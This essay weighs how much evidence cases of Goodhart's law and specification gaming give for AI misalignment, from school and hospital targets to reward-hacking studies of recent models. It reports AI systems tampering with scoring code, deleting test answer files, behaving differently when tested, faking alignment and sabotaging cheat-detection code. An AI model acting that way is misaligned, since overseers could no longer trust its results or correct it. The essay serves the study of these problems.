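A score of 8 almost certainly comes from a gross error, because a good item with an ordinary error is very unlikely to score that high. The score therefore gives very little information about the item's value. Someone who passes over an item scoring 4 for one scoring 8 now ends up with something worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang derive a general result of this kind. They find only a very weak Goodhart effect with normally distributed errors. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, value and score are negatively correlated among the top scores.

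Cheating in Chicago was rather like a gross error, because it was uncommon but could produce enormous gains. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of classrooms cheat, and that half of these have gains large enough to put them in the top group, compared with 3% of honest classrooms. Of every 100 classrooms, 2.5 cheating ones and 2.85 honest ones then reach the top group, so nearly half of that group cheated. A low overall rate of gaming is therefore not very reassuring to someone who plans to reward only the very best scores, as strong optimisation does.

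### The targets nobody writes about

Under the counterfactual solution, a person sets aside what she knows about gamed targets but keeps her general knowledge of people, including that some will cheat when their jobs depend on a number. She would expect some gaming among thousands of targets whether or not the proxy claim is true, so the mere fact that gaming happens has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

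The frequency would tell her much more. For illustration, compare the hypothesis that 60% of targets go badly wrong with the hypothesis that only 20% do. If she picks ten targets at random and finds that six went wrong, the ratio in favour of the higher rate is

(0.6 / 0.2)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.8)⁴ ≈ 46

Suppose someone instead gives her a list of ten failures, collected from a world with 10,000 targets. At either rate there would be at least ten failures to collect, so the ratio is 1. Most writing about Goodhart's law resembles this list, and even a hundred failures collected this way would be almost no evidence of how often targets fail.

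Some targets have worked, but they get less attention than targets that were gamed. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that holding schools accountable for test scores raised achievement. Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the London School of Economics, wrote that there was "no doubt" that the English system had worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times. There must also be many targets that nobody studied because they seemed too dull.

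A proper count would be hard. Undetected gaming looks like success, so the failures are undercounted too. This happened in England, where much of the data came from the organisations being rated. The same set of targets can also shorten most patients' waits and cause 25 people to lose their sight, so whoever does the counting must decide how to classify it. The Chicago and English studies measured how many classrooms or trusts gamed a target, but testing the proxy claim requires knowing how many targets led people away from the goal.

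The problem may also be worse for machines than for institutions. A head teacher can try only a few ways of raising scores in a year, and her conscience or her colleagues may rule some of them out. Training tries far more variations and keeps whatever scores well. So the measured cases offer modest support for the proxy claim, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5 as an illustration. They establish that skilled people can produce meaningless high scores even under serious oversight, but not that they usually do.

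### People who already had other plans

The evidence for the goal-divergence claim, G, is weaker still. A Chicago teacher wanted to keep her job and avoid trouble for her school long before anyone judged her by test scores. The target gave her a new way to serve interests she already had.

The details fit this explanation well. Cheating rose where the threat of probation was real, fell where it was harder, and was more common in classrooms where more of the pupils' scores counted officially. Bevan and Hood similarly expect gaming from people who have a motive and an opportunity. None of this depends on G being true. If someone assigns the Chicago results a probability of 0.95 given G and 0.94 given not-G, the results raise her probability for G from 0.5 to about 0.503.

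Institutions might provide more evidence about G if their targets change what people pursue. Bevan and Hood cite Julian Le Grand's argument that targets can turn "knights" into "knaves" by rewarding people who produce the right numbers. They add that honest staff may learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming as well. Optimisation would then have changed what these people pursue, but they would be pursuing the target itself, which is exactly what the system rewarded. G predicts that they would come to want something else, so if anything, such cases count slightly against it.

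Self-interest also explains much of the evidence for the proxy claim, and an AI system has no career to protect. The school and hospital scandals are still relevant to AI, because a search for high scores can find a loophole without any self-interest. But how likely frightened managers are to game a target is a poor guide to how likely gaming is in training.

### What follows without any institutions

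The learning-of-entailment solution fits the history of Goodhart's remark. Goodhart had noticed that relationships broke down when they were used for control but, by his own account, had no deeper analysis. The economist Robert Lucas supplied one, arguing that people change their behaviour when the authorities change their controls. An economist who already knew about the failed monetary targets could reasonably become more confident in Lucas's theory after seeing that it explained them. But the theory is about people who respond to incentives, so this again supports the self-interest explanation.

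The arithmetic of noisy scores holds whatever institutions do. If the errors are independent and normal, the top scorers are on average worse than their scores, whether they are pupils, hospitals or computer programs. A reader who works through the derivation for the first time may rightly become more confident that optimising a stand-in leads to disappointment. After that, stories about schools can't make that part of the claim more certain, because it is a theorem.

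But the theorem is weaker than the proxy claim. If the errors are normally distributed, a high score overstates quality but is still evidence of it. High scores miss the goal altogether only if the errors have heavy tails or one of the other three mechanisms operates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the strong effect may apply to essentially any algorithm that changes the complex environment it works in. Whether it does in a particular case depends on how the errors are distributed and whether they are independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption.

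How large the effect is in AI training therefore remains an open question, which only measurements of AI training can answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, studies systems that developers train against a reward model, a program that has learned to score answers. The causal mechanism can arise when long answers tend to be better because they contain more information. A reward model that learns to favour length will then encourage longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial mechanism, because the models they tested were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model. They warned that their results might not hold for systems capable of doing so.

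Even a large effect would leave most of the catastrophe claim, C, unproved. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats an "extinction-level" Goodhart's law as a separate hypothesis, and notes that earlier work on Goodhart's law did not directly address which models would be informative about that hypothesis. Suppose C has a probability of 0.2 if the proxy claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If institutional gaming has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of the proxy claim from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of C rises from 0.15 to 0.16.

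## How much do early cases of specification gaming confirm?

Self-interest explains much of the cheating in schools and hospitals, but it can't explain why a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle rode in circles. Researchers call this specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Because the early cases involve machines, they bear on the proxy claim more directly than school tests and waiting lists do. But people collected these cases because they were striking, which is a large weakness in the evidence.

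### The cases

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko wrote and tested its own rules of thumb for making discoveries, in fields from naval fleet design to computer chips. Each rule had a score, called Worth, meant to reflect its usefulness. *EURISKO* (1983) reports that one of the first rules the program wrote, H59, soon had nearly the highest score possible, and that Lenat at first could not see why. H59 got its score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally moved a small part of the code to where no rule could change it.

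*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells how Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks in 1994. On land, a creature's score was its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but at first he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep going. He stopped this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed. In water, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, which caused errors in the simulator's arithmetic that pushed them along at impossible speeds.

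In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it circled near the start. To see why, suppose the program earned one point for every metre it got closer. A straight ride to a goal 1,000 metres away would earn 1,000 points once. A circle 60 metres across would earn about 60 points a lap, since half of each lap brings the bicycle closer, so after 17 laps the circling program would be ahead and could keep circling. If it also lost a point for every metre it moved away, each full lap would earn zero points overall. With a different reward, the program learned to reach the goal.

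*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a ten-transistor circuit that would oscillate steadily at 25 kilohertz. Earlier trials that rewarded only oscillation had failed, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. Some circuits then scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and those signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

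OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that was supposed to finish a boat race in the video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

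In a sixth case, from Lehman and colleagues' collection, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a broken sorting program to GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. They tested whether the program's output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order.

### How people collected them

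Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes through digital evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the 32 describe clever solutions that the researchers were glad to have, rather than failures. Victoria Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* merges several existing lists and includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

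Neither collection counts the runs that went well, because neither was meant to measure how common gaming is. Lehman and colleagues wanted to preserve stories that researchers had passed on by word of mouth, and they suggest that a survey of the field could find out how often such surprises occur.

The papers behind the cases also report successes. In Bird and Layzell's experiment, 10 of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Early papers rarely give such a count, and Bird and Layzell don't give one for the radios, saying only that there were "some". OpenAI remarks that rewarding an imperfect but measurable stand-in for the goal often works well. Retellings of the cases seldom include these details.

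Scientific papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. A paper about a walking robot may never mention the earlier scoring rules that produced robots that fell over. So gaming is probably more common than the papers suggest, but less common than the lists suggest.

### Counting the runs behind a list

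The number of entries on a list depends on three quantities:

entries = runs × gaming rate × share of cases that reach the list

Suppose researchers have carried out 100,000 runs and a list has 60 entries. These figures are illustrative.

| Gaming rate | Cases expected | Share that must reach the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | impossible, since 60 is more than all of them |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 60% |
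| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 0.6% |

If the compilers stop at 60 cases because they consider that enough, a list of that length is nearly certain whether the rate of specification gaming is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, so the likelihood ratio between those two rates is about 1. Knowing what share of cases gets reported would help, but nobody knows it.

The list does set a minimum rate: sixty real cases in 100,000 runs would mean at least 6 in 10,000, which is enough to refute the claim that specification gaming never happens. But this minimum depends on a guess about the total number of runs. If there were ten million, it would fall to 6 in a million.

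Counted runs are far more informative. If someone runs a system 100 times and it games its objective once, the likelihood ratio for a rate of 1 in 100 over a rate of 1 in 10 is

(0.01 / 0.1)¹ × (0.99 / 0.9)⁹⁹ ≈ 1,250

One unremarkable batch of 100 runs does more to settle the rate than 60 memorable stories.

### What should an engineer have expected?

The counterfactual solution requires an engineer who has never seen a case of specification gaming. For human evolution, it was almost impossible to imagine such an outsider, but real engineers were once in this position, and some of them recorded what they expected. OpenAI's staff put the boat-racing game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that its score would reflect finishing the race.

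Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs he always used in the test. He changed the inputs to match normal conditions, but speeds still rose, because a program that used its methods for copying faster only half the time had an even chance of passing.

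The people involved gave a low probability to the particular failure they met. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes such failures look more predictable than they were. But they had asked researchers for surprises, so anyone who saw a problem coming had little to send them. A researcher can also be surprised by one failure while fully expecting failures somewhere.

An engineer who thought about the amount of searching would have expected some. Sims typically bred 300 creatures at a time and kept a fifth of them, so 100 generations meant testing about 24,000 different creatures. Say that one creature in 10,000 happens to exploit a flaw. The chance that at least one of them turns up is

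1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

and if it scores well, it will have many offspring.

She should therefore have expected a list like Krakovna's on almost any view. If the proxy claim is true, the probability of such a list is close to 1. If the claim is false, gaming can still happen occasionally, so the list is ruled out only if gaming never happens. Someone who gives that a 5% probability, assuming the proxy claim is false, gets a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. The list then raises their probability for the proxy claim from 0.5 to about 0.51.

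The cases better support the narrower claim that a long search will often find a loophole when it is easier to reach than the intended solution. Peter Krcah, for example, tried two ways of scoring creatures on jumping. He first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose, and some of the winners were motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

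### Bad software and careless objectives

A sceptic could offer the simple rival explanation that early simulators were full of bugs, early objectives were written hastily, and more careful engineering would have prevented these cases.

| Case | Source of the failure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Rules could edit the record behind their own scores | Lenat protected part of the code |
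| Falling creatures | Speed from falling counted as speed | Sims let creatures settle first |
| Twitching swimmers | Errors in the simulator's arithmetic | Sims corrected the simulator |
| Bicycle | No penalty for moving away from the goal | A different reward worked |
| Radio | Noise earned credit | Half of the runs worked anyway |
| Boat | Points for targets, none for progress | OpenAI proposed learning from human players |

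Bugs explain only some of the cases in the table. Bird and Layzell tested every circuit in real hardware, not a simulator, and the boat's behaviour did not depend on a fault in the game. Careless objectives explain more of them. The bicycle, radio and boat programs all earned credit for something short of the goal. This common practice, called reward shaping, helps because a program learns slowly if it gets credit only at the end. Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's behaviour to shaping that changed which strategy scored best, a specific mistake that engineers can look for.

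Together, the sceptic's two explanations fit the cases about as well as the proxy claim does, and the repairs slightly favour the sceptic's view. But the repairs were not always easy. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the new results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

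The two views differ mainly in what they imply about later systems, so we can't decide between them using old cases, however many we collect. If carelessness caused the gaming, it should become rarer as engineers gain experience. But if the cause is strong optimisation of a score that leaves something out, gaming should continue, and it may get worse as systems become better at searching.

### One name for many failures

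Before anyone compiled lists of these cases, they looked unrelated. Lenat classed H59 as a strange bug. Bird and Layzell presented their radio as a positive result because the device had evolved a new sense, much as the bones of the mammalian ear evolved from parts of a jaw. Researchers told other cases as funny stories at conferences.

On the learning-of-entailment solution, seeing that one description fits all the early cases could itself be a discovery. A reader who knew each case separately might notice that the same thing had happened with a program that wrote rules, simulated animals, an agent learning to ride a bicycle and a physical circuit. She could reasonably become more confident that the cause was optimising a score rather than the peculiarities of one method.

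She should not become much more confident. The compilers included only cases that fitted the description, so it is unsurprising that all of them fit. The sceptic can also explain every case, so the proxy claim is not the only available explanation in Eva and Hartmann's sense. The description was most useful for what it implied about systems that did not exist yet. If optimising a score causes the gaming, language models trained on scores should game them too, and in 2018 that prediction could still have turned out to be false.

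### From current failures to future danger

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023) tries to draw a larger conclusion from two kinds of failure: language models that make offensive or confidently false statements, and game-playing programs that exploit their rewards. He counts both as misalignment, meaning that the system's goals do not conform to what its designers want. A chess program that loses to mediocre players is incompetent rather than misaligned, because it has the right goal but fails to achieve it.

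From these cases he infers that misalignment

- can be hard to detect, predict and remedy;
- does not depend on one architecture or training method;
- tends to make a system less useful;
- is the default outcome of machine learning.

He then argues that the risk grows with capability, because a more capable system can do more harm if misaligned and will also be harder to align.

Two kinds of failure can't show that misalignment is the "default". Dung picked them because they are failures, so they have the same defect as the lists. Showing that misalignment is the usual result of machine learning requires evidence that includes the systems that turned out well, or a theoretical reason to think there are few of them.

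His notion of a goal also limits the conclusion. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he says that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict or understand what it does. He adds that in reinforcement learning, the reward function determines the system's goals. By that standard, the boat program's goal was exactly what its training rewarded, so its case does not support the goal-divergence claim, G.

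Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* quotes another objection, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said in 2023 that customers and regulators would put "huge pressures" on companies to get rid of unaligned systems. Dung's third point supports this objection, since companies have every reason to fix a fault that makes a product less useful, but his first point weakens it, because customers can only complain about failures they notice. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of failure. Invented facts annoy users quickly, whereas a program that passes its tests by cheating may satisfy everyone for months.

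Dung's conclusion that alignment gets harder with capability is still disputed. According to Transformer, AI safety researchers in an informal 2021 survey gave estimates of the chance of serious risks from misalignment that ranged from below 5% to above 95%. Even a badly misaligned system might not be catastrophic. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misalignment and power-seeking as separate steps in the argument, and the example of a boat circling a lagoon is evidence only of misalignment.

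### Tests that count the runs

Since 2025, researchers have measured gaming in recent systems, which most of them call "reward hacking". *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes leading models that exploited bugs in scoring code or tampered with a task instead of solving it. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could read the scoring code, but in under 1% of runs on a broader set.

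Unlike the boat program, which had no concept of what a race was for, the models METR tested showed that they understood users did not want this behaviour, and they disavowed cheating when asked. Careless scoring code still made the cheating possible, but misunderstanding what users wanted no longer explains it.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. It deceived people and faked agreement with its developers' aims, and when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

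Of the machine results here, this one bears most directly on G, because the model picked up aims that its training objective did not include. The experiment shows that cheating can spread into worse behaviour, but not how often it would in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the hints and chose tasks with known loopholes. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable partly fixed the problem. It kept cheating, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

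Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how models behave when they work together, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

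In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The table shows how often five of the tested models cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
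| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so no single figure for how often AI systems game their objectives would describe these models. A different set of scenarios would presumably give different rates.

### Which results did the old cases predict?

Someone who took the old cases seriously in 2018 could have predicted that later systems would exploit faulty tests of computer code. GenProg had already done it with the empty list. In another experiment, one of its programs deleted the files that held the correct answers, so the test gave every program a perfect score. METR has reported similar behavior in models that tamper with scoring code. Dung's claim that the problem doesn't depend on one architecture has also held up.

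The early cases supported a real prediction, that some future system would exploit some test, but this was almost as safe as predicting that some future program would have a bug. They gave no reason to expect the more surprising results, such as models that cheat while knowing it is unwanted, cheating that turns into sabotage, or agents that copy cheating from one another. They also gave no reason to expect models to differ so much on the same tests.

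The high rates are hard to reconcile with the sceptic's account, because inexperience can't explain them. By 2026 developers had known about reward hacking for a decade, and two large companies had still released models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs.

The low rates count against a different view, that strong optimisation makes heavy cheating unavoidable. They also count against the simplest reading of Dung's argument, on which gaming should get worse as models become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and they had the two lowest rates of the five. The comparison is rough, since their developers may have worked harder to prevent gaming. But if that work can bring the rate below 1%, then gaming can be reduced with effort, as the sceptic predicted.

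One way to weigh both is to ask how probable each would have been beforehand. As an illustration, let rates above 50% in some major models have a probability of 0.6 if the proxy claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Given those high rates, let a rate below 1% in another leading model have a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for the two results together is

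(0.6 / 0.2) × (0.5 / 0.8) ≈ 1.9

which would raise the proxy claim from 0.5 to about 0.65. The old list, with its ratio of 1.05, raised it to 0.51. Since these are recent results that a reader could have had real expectations about, they also avoid Glymour's problem.

A cheating rate of 0.8% is less reassuring for a large team of agents than for a single agent. If 256 agents each cheated independently at that rate, the chance that at least one would cheat is 1 − 0.992²⁵⁶, or about 87%. Vaid's results suggest that the agents would not stay independent for long once one had cheated.

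Anyone who knows the measured rates learns practically nothing more from the old list about how often current models cheat. The list is still useful as a catalogue of things to check. For example, Ofria's programs passed his test by behaving differently whenever they received the test's inputs. Gray Swan's 0.8% rate comes from runs in 25 test scenarios, so an engineer who remembers Ofria's programs will want to know whether the same model cheats as rarely when nothing suggests a test.
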